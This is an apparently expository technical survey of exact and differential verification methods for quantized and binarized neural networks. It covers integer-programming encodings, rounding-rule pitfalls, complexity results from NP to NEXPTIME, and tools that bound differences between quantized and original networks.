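The time limit was one minute for the smallest MNIST network and one hour for the others. On ACAS Xu, integer programming was faster on the queries it solved but left more queries undecided. It solved only 140 with one thread. Running eight differently configured searches in parallel halved the number of timeouts, so Mistry and colleagues suspect that a single search can get stuck in an unhelpful part of the problem.

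They also report that their method is 15 times as fast as that of Henzinger and colleagues on MNIST, which overstates the difference on typical images. Their average time is 5.5 seconds against 90, but the medians are 5.4 and 5 seconds. Their integer program has the advantage on hard images, since it finished all 800 of its queries. Their count of 288 timeouts for the bit-vector method appears to be too high. It equals 800 minus the 512 queries that Henzinger and colleagues solved, but only 655 were attempted, so 143 failed.

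### One yes-or-no variable for each output value

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses integer programming, but treats the shift, rounding and clamp as one step function. Each possible output value gets a 0-or-1 variable. One constraint requires exactly one of these variables to be 1, another sets the output to the corresponding value, and two more require the neuron's sum to lie in the range that produces that value. Each neuron therefore needs only four constraints, however many bits its output has.

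In one example, a neuron computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and clamps it between 0 and 63. Encoding this would take 64 yes-or-no variables, one for each possible output. But if x₁ lies between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6, the quotient is at most 7.875, so the output is between 0 and 8 and nine variables are enough. QVIP computes such intervals for every neuron before it calls Gurobi.

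Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the improved bit-vector method on 6-bit MNIST networks, using one thread and two hours per image.

| Layers | Change per pixel, in grey levels | Images | Solved by bit-vectors | Solved by QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 100, 10 | 1 | 98 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 784, 100, 10 | 4 | 99 | 0% | 80.8% |
| 784, 64, 32, 10 | 1 | 50 | 42% | 98% |
| 784, 64, 32, 10 | 4 | 49 | 0% | 20.4% |

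On the 784-100-10 network at a change of two grey levels, the bit-vector method solved 22 of 100 images in a total of 3,505 seconds. QVIP solved the same 22 in about 3 seconds.

They then varied the precision from 4 to 10 bits and the permitted change from 2 to 30 grey levels. Extra bits sometimes made verification harder and sometimes easier. For the network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes and a change of six grey levels, QVIP with 28 threads solved 26% of the images at 4 bits, 4% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits, in about a second each. The hard queries were those near the limit of a network's robustness, since far from that limit either a proof or a counterexample is easy to find.

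In these tests, extra bits also made the networks more robust, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues had found no consistent pattern. Giacobbe and colleagues rounded networks after training, but Zhang and colleagues used quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding while it adjusts the weights. For one architecture, Zhang's group computed the largest change per pixel that left the class unchanged. It averaged 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits, although accuracy was about 97% at both. These averages cover only the images on which the calculation finished, 59 of 100 at 4 bits and 68 of 100 at 6 bits.

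### Why integer programming is usually faster

A bit-vector formula grows with the precision, whereas an integer program keeps a neuron's whole weighted sum as one linear expression. Mistry and colleagues found that their running times stayed fairly stable between 4 and 16 bits. They attribute this to Gurobi, which stores every variable as a float64 number regardless of the network's format. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else choices in the bit-vector formula also slow its solver.

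Integer programming solvers also use relaxation. They temporarily let the integer variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program that they can solve quickly. If the linear program has no solution, the solver can discard that branch of its search.

But Gurobi calculates in floating point, so an exact encoding does not protect against the rounding errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited in MIPVerify. Quantized networks are less prone to such errors because their weights and activations are small integers, but the large constant M puts numbers of very different magnitudes back into the same inequality. Taking M from each neuron's interval keeps it as small as possible.

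The choice of the constant c also affects how well the encoding withstands numerical error. Mistry and colleagues recommend 1 − 2^-2B for B-bit numbers, which is only 0.000015 below 1 for 8 bits. For 16 bits the difference is about 2 × 10^-10, smaller than the 10^-9 tolerance they set in Gurobi for treating a number as an integer. The solver might then accept 12 as the result of rounding 13 down. Choosing a separate c for each shift avoids this. For a shift of two bits, c can be anything from 0.75 up to but not including 1, and 0.875 leaves an equal margin on both sides.

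In 2023, researchers began to combine integer programming with faster incomplete methods. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) first run a gradient-based search for counterexamples and use bound propagation to reduce the solver's work. They report better speed and scalability than earlier exact methods on image networks quantized with PyTorch.

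### Binarized networks

Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization. Their weights are −1 or 1, sometimes also 0, and each hidden neuron outputs one of two values depending on the sign of its sum. The output therefore depends only on whether enough of the neuron's inputs have the right value, a condition that translates naturally into a Boolean formula. Narodytska and colleagues verified such networks with SAT solvers in 2018, before there was an exact method for networks quantized to several bits.

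The most recent results are in Kim and Luedtke's *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025). They chose integer programming because it can easily handle different measures of distance. Most of their experiments limit the sum of all pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A limit of 4, for example, allows four pixels to change from black to white.

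Earlier integer programs solved a separate problem for each competing class, so a digit classifier needed nine. Kim and Luedtke combine these into one by letting the solver choose the competing class. They also look for neurons whose output cannot change. If the pixels change by at most ε in total, the sum in a first-layer neuron changes by at most 2ε, because the network doubles each input before multiplying it by a weight of −1, 0 or 1. If ε is 4 and the sum starts at 9, the neuron stays on for every allowed change. Fixing such neurons limits the possible inputs to the next layer, where the method repeats the test. It then searches for constraints on pairs of neurons, such as two that can never be on together.

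These additions tighten the relaxation, which is otherwise very loose because the constants M are large. The table shows the largest total change each version could verify within an hour per attempt, averaged over ten MNIST images.

| Hidden layers | One problem per class | Combined problem | With fixed neurons and pair constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 2.95 | 4.30 | 5.45 |
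| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 |

The method makes no difference on the smallest network but improves the result sixfold on the largest. The numbers are lower bounds on robustness, because an attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure. Larger networks are harder to verify, so the decline down the table does not prove that they are more fragile.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

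A developer who can still change the network can also train it to make the proof easy. In a separate 2020 paper on binarized networks, Jia and Rinard used training that encouraged low thresholds and weights of zero, both of which shorten the constraint for each neuron. With a SAT solver adapted to these constraints, they obtained the first exact robustness results for convolutional binarized networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that verification was hundreds to thousands of times as fast as for real-valued networks of the same design.

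For networks quantized to several bits, Lechner and colleagues introduced quantization-aware interval bound propagation in 2023. Training computes an interval for every neuron over the whole input region, including the effects of rounding and clamping, and adjusts the weights to improve both the worst-case margin and ordinary accuracy. After training, the same kind of intervals can often prove robustness without a solver. When they are too loose, a complete procedure splits the region into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on a GPU. The splitting eventually stops because the inputs are integers.

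This is probably the most practical approach for a new product. It doesn't help someone who has to verify a network already in use, because retraining would create a different network.

### How large the networks are

The table lists the largest networks from the solver experiments above, counting the inputs as neurons.

| Year | Network | Neurons | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Four-layer convolutional MNIST network | 2,238 | 6 bits | Robust for 99% of tested images, median 3 h 39 min |
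| 2022 | MNIST, hidden layers of 256 and 256 | 1,306 | 8 bits | 100 of 100 queries, average 162 s |
| 2022 | MNIST, hidden layer of 100 | 894 | 4 to 10 bits | Most queries solved, but only 28% in the hardest setting |
| 2025 | MNIST, hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 | 1,894 | 1 bit, with some zero weights | Average total pixel change of 3.88 verified |

The convolutional network comes from Giacobbe and colleagues, who could not solve the verification problem for any image at 7 bits or above. The 8-bit network has about 269,000 parameters, and the binarized one has 623,000 weights. Real-number verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons. The results for several bits are at least four years old, so newer solvers and computers would probably shorten the solving times. But MobileNet, one of the networks that Jacob and colleagues quantized for phones, is much larger, with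 millions of parameters.

### Matching the encoding to the device

A solver can prove a property of the wrong network if the encoding rounds differently from the device. Published descriptions don't always make the rounding rule clear. Giacobbe and colleagues write that their networks round towards zero, but the shift in their formula rounds down. Henzinger and colleagues describe rounding to the nearest value, but their formula also rounds down. QVIP's formula rounds to the nearest integer, so its comparison with the bit-vector method may involve slightly different networks.

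Three test values are enough to distinguish the common rules:

| Rule | 12.75 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 12 | 12 | −13 |
| Towards zero | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| Nearest, ties up | 13 | 13 | −12 |
| Nearest, ties away from zero | 13 | 13 | −13 |
| Nearest, ties to even | 13 | 12 | −12 |

How a device rounds negative values can affect the result even though ReLU sets them to 0. If the device adds the bias after the shift, a sum of −12.5 and a bias of 13 give 0 when the shift rounds down and 1 when it rounds towards zero. If the device adds the bias before the shift, both rules give the same result in a hidden layer, because any negative total becomes 0. The number of rounding steps can also change the result. Rounding 12.4375 directly to the nearest integer gives 12, but rounding it first to the nearest half gives 12.5, which then becomes 13 if ties round up.

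The encoding must also use the correct clamping limits. Mistry and colleagues give a general formula that produces the correct limits for signed 8-bit numbers, −128 and 127, but their worked examples use −256 and 255. A verifier with the wider limits would leave a value of 200 unchanged where the device outputs 127. On overflow, some hardware wraps around to the other end of the range instead of clamping. Bit-vector solvers can represent wraparound directly, but Mistry and colleagues note that it is difficult to encode in an integer program.

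These exact encodings scale by powers of two, so a shift is sufficient. The TensorFlow Lite scheme also multiplies by a stored constant. The quantized node from the beginning had a multiplier of 0.01, which the device represents with a 31-bit constant and a further shift of six bits. Encoding this as one shift of 37 bits would leave far too little room for c. The step function in QVIP is an alternative. The output never decreases as the integer total increases, so a short program can run the device's own conversion code and record the total at which each new output begins. With that multiplier, totals from 4,050 to 4,149 all give 41. These boundaries are integers, so the solver does not have to distinguish tiny fractions.

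The input region should also be stated in integers. If the input values are 1/32 apart, a radius of 0.05 includes only one step in each direction, and a radius of 0.03 includes none, so a proof for the smaller radius would cover only the original input.

Before relying on the encoding, the user should test it against the deployed integer code:

1. Run the conversion from the 32-bit total to the 8-bit output for every total the layer can produce, and compare the results with the encoding. There are at most about 4.3 billion totals, so this test can be exhaustive.
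2. Fix the network's input in the encoding, which leaves the solver only one solution, and compare every neuron's value with the device's. The test inputs should include some that cause ties, negative sums and clamping.
3. Run every reported counterexample on the device. If the device does not reproduce the violation, the encoding or the solver is wrong.
4. Ask the solver to prove a property that is false for a known input. If it reports a proof, its other proofs are not trustworthy either.

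## The computational complexity of verifying quantized networks

Exact methods have verified quantized networks with up to about two thousand neurons, while real-number verifiers can handle more than a million. Better software might close that gap, or verifying quantized networks might be inherently harder. In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues published a theorem that seemed to show it is harder. Alsmann and colleagues believe many readers have misunderstood the theorem, and they prove that, for networks that devices actually run, verification is in the same complexity class as for real-number networks.

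### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the question is whether a network has a counterexample, and the certificate can be the counterexample. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, but the certificate's length and the time needed to check it can be exponential.

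NP is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in NEXPTIME. Researchers generally believe that all three differ. NEXPTIME provably differs from NP, as Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question. It was still open after AI systems proved an algebraic analogue in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

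### The PSPACE-hardness theorem

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula. Their formulas can test bit strings for equality and combine them with bitwise AND, OR and NOT. For example, a formula can express that an output is even, which linear inequalities on the output cannot.

The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into verification problems. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Consider the formula "for every a and every b, there is a c that is true exactly when a and b differ". Since a and b have four combinations, the network works with four-bit numbers and reserves one bit for each combination:

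| Variable | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network produces the constants 0101 for a and 0011 for b. The number for c comes from the input, so choosing an input means choosing a value of c for each combination of a and b. The specification is that evaluating "c is true exactly when a and b differ" bit by bit on the three numbers never gives 1111. A counterexample is therefore a choice of c that makes the condition true in all four cases. Since 0110 is such a choice, the original formula is true.

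If the formula required c to be chosen before b is known, c could depend only on a. The network enforces this by taking two bits from the input and repeating them, so c can only be 0000, 0101, 1010 or 1111. None of these values works, so the formula with this requirement is false.

The network builds its constants by shifting. To make 0101, it shifts 1111 right by one place to get 0111 and by two places to get 0011, then subtracts the second from the first to get 0100. It then shifts 0100 right by two places to get 0001 and adds the two to get 0101.

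With 30 "for every" variables instead of two, each number has 2^30 bits, more than a billion. The verification problem is still short because its widths and shifts are written in binary, and 2^30 has only 31 binary digits. Each variable needs at most 64 neurons.

### Why people read it as a result about quantization

On its own, deciding whether a bit-vector formula of this kind can be true is in NP. Verifying a real-number ReLU network against a linear specification is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues therefore attributed the extra difficulty to the quantized network. They wrote that verifying quantized networks "is a harder problem" and gave this as one reason for the gap in scale.

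However, the comparison changes the arithmetic, the specification language and how the bit width is stated, all at once. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledged that their specification language is richer than the combinations of linear inequalities people usually verify, but they did not discuss what would happen if the width were part of the problem's size. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) remarked that the problem would then presumably be in NP.

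### Networks that are already quantized

Alsmann and colleagues proved this by treating two cases separately. In the first, the verifier receives a network whose weights are already in the machine's format. In the second, it receives exact fractions and a number format that it has to apply itself.

For a network already in the machine's format, the problem is in NP by a short argument:

1. Guess an input. An image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each takes 6,272 bits.
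2. Run the network on it, with all the rounding and clamping that the machine performs.
3. Check whether the input is in the permitted region and the output violates the property.

Each step takes polynomial time. The specification can be linear or a bit-vector formula, because evaluating a formula on known bits is easy even when finding bits that satisfy it is hard. For real-number networks, the usual proof works by guessing which ReLUs are on and then solving a linear program to find the input.

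The problem is also NP-hard, because a small network can represent 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of satisfying a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". "Not r" becomes 1 − r. If s is the sum of a clause's three values, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 when at least one value is 1, and 0 otherwise. To check that all n clauses hold, the network adds their outputs, subtracts n − 1 and applies ReLU. Another small component ensures that the inputs are 0 or 1. A low-precision format can store the parameters exactly, and no sum of clause outputs exceeds n, so about log₂ n bits for whole numbers are enough.

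Quantization therefore leaves the problem NP-complete, with linear or bit-vector specifications.

### What changes when the width is in binary

The short argument fails if the problem specifies a huge width in a few digits. A width of one billion takes ten digits to write, but an input of that width takes a billion bits to guess. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere, in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, give a practical example in which a 138-byte file encodes the question of whether x + y can differ from y + x for million-bit x and y. Translating this question into a formula about single bits produced a 1 GB file.

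The table shows the results that Alsmann and colleagues collected or proved. In the last three rows, the format is part of the input and its width is written in binary.

| What the verifier receives | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network with exact fractions and exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
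| Exact fractions and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions and a floating-point format with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

According to a table by Alsmann and colleagues, the complexity rises from NP to PSPACE only with both a bit-vector specification and a binary-coded width. Their introduction attributes the rise to the specification language and not to quantization, but bit-vector specifications alone don't cause it, since the problem remains NP-complete for a network that is already quantized.

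The proof for linear specifications with a binary-coded width is less convincing than the rest. It assumes that quantizing the network takes polynomial time, but storing the weight 1/3 with a billion fractional bits takes a billion digits. It also relies on the fact that a solvable linear program has a short solution, but the format may be unable to represent that solution. For example, a network might multiply its input by 3/4 and round down, with the specification requiring an output of exactly 1/4. In real arithmetic, the solution is 1/3. With six fractional bits, the only solution is 0.010110 in binary, and with a billion fractional bits, it has about a billion digits. A short description of that number might still serve as a certificate, but the proof doesn't show that such a description always exists.

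Deployed networks are already in the machine's format, so this doubt does not affect them. The device has to store every bit, so the width cannot be exponentially larger than the network. Alsmann and colleagues justify the binary-coded case with the example of a network supplied with a recommended bit width, written as an ordinary number. That is realistic, but the recommended width would be 8 or 16 bits, not a billion. The PSPACE theorem therefore doesn't explain why solvers struggled with digit classifiers quantized to 6 bits.

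### Processing a billion-bit number with little memory

For fixed-point formats, the PSPACE upper bound comes from processing long numbers without storing them. To multiply 6 by 3, a program can read the binary digits of 6, which are 110, from right to left:

- The digit 0 gives 0, so the program writes 0.
- The digit 1 gives 3. The program writes 1 and carries 1.
- The last digit gives 3, and the carry makes it 4. The program writes 0 and carries 2.
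- The remaining carry is 10 in binary, so the result is 10010, or 18.

The carry never exceeds 2, however long the number is. In a neuron's sum, the carry is at most roughly the number of inputs times the largest weight, which also doesn't depend on how long the numbers are.

Alsmann and colleagues apply this to the whole network by reading one bit of every input and output at a time. The procedure reads a number's sign last, so it guesses at the start which ReLUs are on and checks the guesses when it reaches the sign. It also guesses whether rounding will add a carry and checks that guess against the fraction it rounds off. The bitwise operations and equality tests in the specification compare bits in the same position, so the procedure can evaluate them as it goes.

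At any moment, the procedure needs to store only the carries, the guesses, the discarded fractions and a position counter. For a billion-bit number, the counter takes 30 bits. The memory can be in exponentially many states, but by a standard result, a program can search for a path through them in polynomial space.

### Why floating point is harder to classify

Adding two floating-point numbers requires aligning them first. To add 1.101 × 2^0 to 1.011 × 2^3, the machine shifts the smaller number's significand, 1.101, right by three places. A procedure that reads both significands together has to store three digits until they line up.

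If the exponent width is constant, the largest possible shift is too. Float32 and bfloat16 both have 8 exponent bits, so storing 255 digits is enough at any precision, and the PSPACE bound still holds. But if the exponent width can vary, the largest shift grows exponentially with it, and 30 exponent bits allow shifts of about a billion places. The procedure would have to store that many digits, which takes more than polynomial memory. The best known upper bound is then NEXPTIME, obtained by guessing an exponentially long input and running the network on it. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is NEXPTIME-hard or can be solved in PSPACE.

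When bit widths are written in binary, the complexity of deciding whether a bit-vector formula is satisfiable also depends heavily on which shifts are allowed. In *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere show that the problem is NP-complete with only bitwise operations and equality, PSPACE-complete when shifts by one place are added, and NEXPTIME-complete when shifts by any constant are allowed. They attribute the differences to how far apart two bits can be and still interact. Allowing addition without the longer shifts keeps the problem in PSPACE because a carry moves only one place at a time.

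This suggests that the problem studied by Henzinger and colleagues is harder than their theorem states. They let each neuron shift by any distance written in binary, and their proof uses exponentially long shifts. The fixed-point networks in the table have no such operation, so the PSPACE upper bound doesn't cover networks that do. A network that outputs copies of its inputs, some of them shifted, can express the shifts in Fröhlich and colleagues' hardest kind of formula, and the specification can express the rest of the formula. This makes the problem NEXPTIME-hard, and Henzinger and colleagues had already noted that it is in NEXPTIME. The result depends on enormous bit widths, so it doesn't apply to an 8-bit network.

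### Equal classes and unequal running times

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-number solvers, but this goes further than their results. NP-complete problems can be translated into one another in polynomial time, but the translation can make a problem much larger, and the algorithms for the two problems can have very different running times.

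An exhaustive search of a real-number network goes through the on-off patterns of its ReLUs, and an ACAS Xu network has up to 2^300 of them. For a quantized network, the search can go through the inputs instead. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so with 8 bits each there would be 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, which a fast computer could test. An image with 784 8-bit pixels has 2^6272 possible values, which is too many to test.

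A practical solver tries to rule out many cases at once. This is easier in real arithmetic, where fixing each ReLU as active or inactive leaves only a linear program. In a quantized network, rounding even then makes each neuron a step function, with up to 256 levels at 8 bits. Henzinger and colleagues note that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Later integer-programming methods such as QVIP performed better than this suggests and were much faster than the bit-vector methods, although both solve the same NP-complete problem.

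Using fewer bits doesn't guarantee easier verification. Huang and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard's observation that verification scaled worse for binarized networks than for real-valued ones. Jia and Rinard then trained their own binarized networks to be easy to verify, and verification scaled better for these than for real-valued networks, though the complexity class of the general problem is unchanged.

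A worst-case theorem can tell us little about practice. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. But according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

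### Graphs and text as inputs

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, which keeps the guessed counterexample short, but a graph neural network can receive a graph of any size. It stores a list of numbers at each node, and each layer updates that list using the node's own values and the sum of its neighbours' values. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a graph neural network that looks for bot accounts on a social network. A user might want to prove that it flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute, whatever the rest of the social network looks like.

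Verifying quantized graph networks is PSPACE-complete. Unlike the result of Henzinger and colleagues, this result needs only linear specifications and includes the full bit width in the problem's size. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with three bits per number.

Verification is difficult because the unknown graph can be very large. If every node has two neighbours and the network has 30 layers, a counterexample may need a tree with more than two billion nodes. Such a tree can represent every choice of values for the variables in a quantified Boolean formula, with one variable at each level. The verifier can explore the tree one branch at a time and reuse the memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. If the number of layers is fixed and each node has only a few neighbours, the tree is small enough to guess, and finding a counterexample is in NP.

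Global readout, in which each layer also uses a sum over all the nodes in the graph, makes the problem harder still. Chernobrovkin and colleagues proved that it becomes NEXPTIME-complete, again counting the full bit width. Limiting the search to counterexamples with a bounded number of nodes makes the problem NP-complete, but a proof under that limit does not rule out counterexamples among larger graphs.

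For transformer encoders, which process text of any length, finite precision makes verification easier in theory. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. With exact arithmetic, no algorithm can answer this for every encoder in a class that theorists commonly study. Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable, because the numbers that mark positions in the text must eventually repeat. The problem is then in NEXPTIME for encoders with the periodic position markers common in practice, and NEXPTIME-hard if the markers can be arbitrary. Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable. It is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, where 1,000 takes a thousand marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary.

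## Proving that a quantized network agrees with the original

A developer who ships a quantized network usually still has the floating-point original, and may already have verified it. The developer can then try to prove that the quantized network stays close to the original, rather than verify the quantized network from scratch. This can mean bounding the difference between the two networks' outputs over an input region, or proving that both give the same class even if their scores differ.

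### How a difference bound transfers a proof

Suppose the original network's margin is at least 0.4 throughout a region, and each score of the quantized network differs from the original's by at most 0.15. In the worst case, the predicted class's score falls by 0.15 and a competing class's score rises by 0.15. The quantized network's margin is then at least 0.4 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.1, so the predicted class stays the same. If each score could differ by 0.2, the margin could fall to zero and the argument would fail.

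A verifier that only reports "robust" has shown that the original network's margin is positive, which isn't enough to prove that the quantized network agrees with it. The user can instead ask it to prove that the margin exceeds twice the difference bound, here 0.3. It can also help to bound the change in the margin directly, because quantization may shift both scores the same way. If both fall by 0.15, for example, the margin doesn't change.

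The 0.4 can come from a real-number proof. If the difference bound compares the real-number model with the integer arithmetic on the device, the conclusion holds for the deployed quantized network. Nobody runs the original float32 program, so its rounding matters only if the claim is that it agrees with the quantized program.

### Intervals for the difference

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows that computing an output interval for each network and subtracting the two gives a poor bound on their difference, because the subtraction ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. If one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1, the outputs never differ by more than 0.1. But the separate intervals run from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, and subtracting them gives a difference of up to 4.1. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, ran for hours without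 proving that a network agreed with an identical copy of itself.

ReluDiff goes through both networks together and keeps an interval for the difference at every node. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the incoming value changes from z to z + d, their product changes by

w′d + (w′ − w)z.

The first term passes on the old difference, and the second adds the effect of the new weight.

For example, a node that computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ computes 2x₁ − 2x₂ after its weights are rounded. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the sum increases by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is between 0.5 and 1.1 when x₁ is between 4 and 6 and x₂ is between 1 and 5. The ReLU may be on or off, so the difference after it is between 0 and 1.1. For the whole example network, which has four hidden nodes, ReluDiff shows that the output difference lies between −0.53 and 6.81. Computing an interval for each network separately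 and subtracting one from the other gives −25.76 to 22.93.

If the result is too loose, ReluDiff splits the region in two and repeats the calculation. To choose which input to split, it compares the two networks' gradients, because an input that affects both networks equally contributes little to the difference.

Paulsen and colleagues cut the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit floats and used their tool, ReluDiff, to bound how much each network's outputs could change as a result. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds, while the better of two single-network verifiers proved 413. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to three grey levels, ReluDiff proved all 100 bounds for a network with 1,024 hidden nodes in 78 seconds in total. For a network with 4,096 hidden nodes, it proved only 22 of 100 with a limit of half an hour per bound.

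The tool rounds outward in its own calculations, but it treats both networks as functions on real numbers. Its proofs therefore cover the effect of storing weights in 16 bits, but not the rounding that occurs when a machine also calculates in 16 bits. The MNIST bounds were also fairly weak, allowing the predicted class's score to change by up to 1 when scores typically ranged from −10 to 10. Even if the competing scores also changed by at most 1, the original network would need a margin of at least 2 for the proof to transfer to the quantized one.

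### Adding integer activations

Quantizing the activations as well as the weights adds a rounding error at every hidden node, and the clamp can add more. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, extend the difference rule to cover both. Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output, with weights and hidden values in steps of 0.25. The first hidden node computes 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, which becomes 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂. In the original, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Three effects separate the two versions of the node:

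| Source of the difference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: a stored 12 means 12/15 in the original and 12/16 in the quantized network | −0.059 | −0.022 |
| Changed weights | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Rounding the result to a multiple of 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 | 0.133 |

Carrying such intervals to the output bounds the difference between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting separate intervals for the two networks' outputs would give the wider range −0.354 to 0.330. The region contains only 49 inputs, so all of them can be checked, and the largest difference among them is 0.152 in absolute value.

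QEBVerif also has a more precise version that carries linear expressions through both networks, as DeepPoly does for a single network. If this doesn't prove the bound, the tool encodes both networks, with a shared input, as an integer program and checks whether any input makes the difference between their outputs reach the bound. This stage is complete in principle, so it can also refute a bound.

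The table shows how many bounds the interval stage proved for 8-bit MNIST networks. Each network had 150 tasks, made from 30 images and limits between 1 and 8, and each pixel could change by three grey levels.

| Hidden layers | Separate intervals | Difference intervals | With linear expressions | Time per task, last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 135 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 100, 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 | 2.8 s |
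| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 512, 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 | 21 s |
| Four of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 274 s |

Lower precision makes the bounds looser. For the network with two layers of 512 neurons, the best method proved 128 bounds at 8 bits but only 35 at 4 bits. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu network, it proved none of the 25 bounds at the smallest radius, while simple subtraction proved 15. The method's rounding allowances build up over the six hidden layers, whereas the clamp limits how wide the quantized network's own intervals can get.

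Zhang, Song and Sun ran the full method on 2,700 tasks with networks up to the 512-node size, using up to 24 threads and one hour per task. The interval stage alone proved 60.19% of the bounds. With the integer program added, the method settled 85.67%, and giving the solver the difference intervals as extra constraints raised this to 88.59%.

These experiments bound only the score of the class that the original network predicts. To transfer a robustness proof, a user would have to repeat the analysis for the competing classes or add an output that computes the margin. The tool also uses float32 arithmetic and relies on Gurobi, so rounding in the verifier is a separate concern.

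### Guaranteeing the original's class for every input

A difference bound may be stricter than necessary, because a classifier's user needs the right class, not the exact scores. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) looks for the lowest precision that preserves the highest-scoring class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, accept that the quantized network will sometimes disagree with the original and detect the inputs where it might.

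For each class c, the tool CoMPAQt looks for the largest margin d with which the quantized network can predict c while the original predicts another class. If the quantized network predicts c with a margin above d, the original must agree. Checking this at run time takes one comparison and doesn't require running the original.

If the margin is too small, the system runs a more precise version. Suppose the values of d are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network gives a margin of 2. The system skips the 12-bit network, because 2 is below 5, and runs the 16-bit one. If the 16-bit network's margin is above 1, the system returns its class. Otherwise the system runs the original network.

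Finding d is hard because the search covers every possible input rather than a small region. CoMPAQt puts both networks in one mixed-integer program and simplifies the quantized one by letting each activation take any value within half a step of the exact sum. It also adds limits on how far corresponding nodes can differ. If the solver reaches its time limit of an hour and a half per class, it still returns a safe upper bound on d. In a test on one network, the bounds were about 12 times as large without these simplifications and limits.

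The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 50 nodes or two convolutional layers. The table compares the share of test inputs with a guarantee to the share on which the quantized network actually agrees with the original.

| Network | 8 bits, guaranteed / agreeing | 12 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, 50 and 50 | 64.1% / 98.7% | 96.3% / 99.9% | 99.7% / 99.99% |
| Credit default, 50 and 50 | 80.8% / 99.8% | 99.0% / 99.99% | 99.9% / 100% |
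| MNIST, 50 and 50 | 14.0% / 98.7% | 91.0% / 99.9% | 99.4% / 99.99% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.0% / 99.0% | 94.9% / 99.9% | 99.6% / 99.99% |

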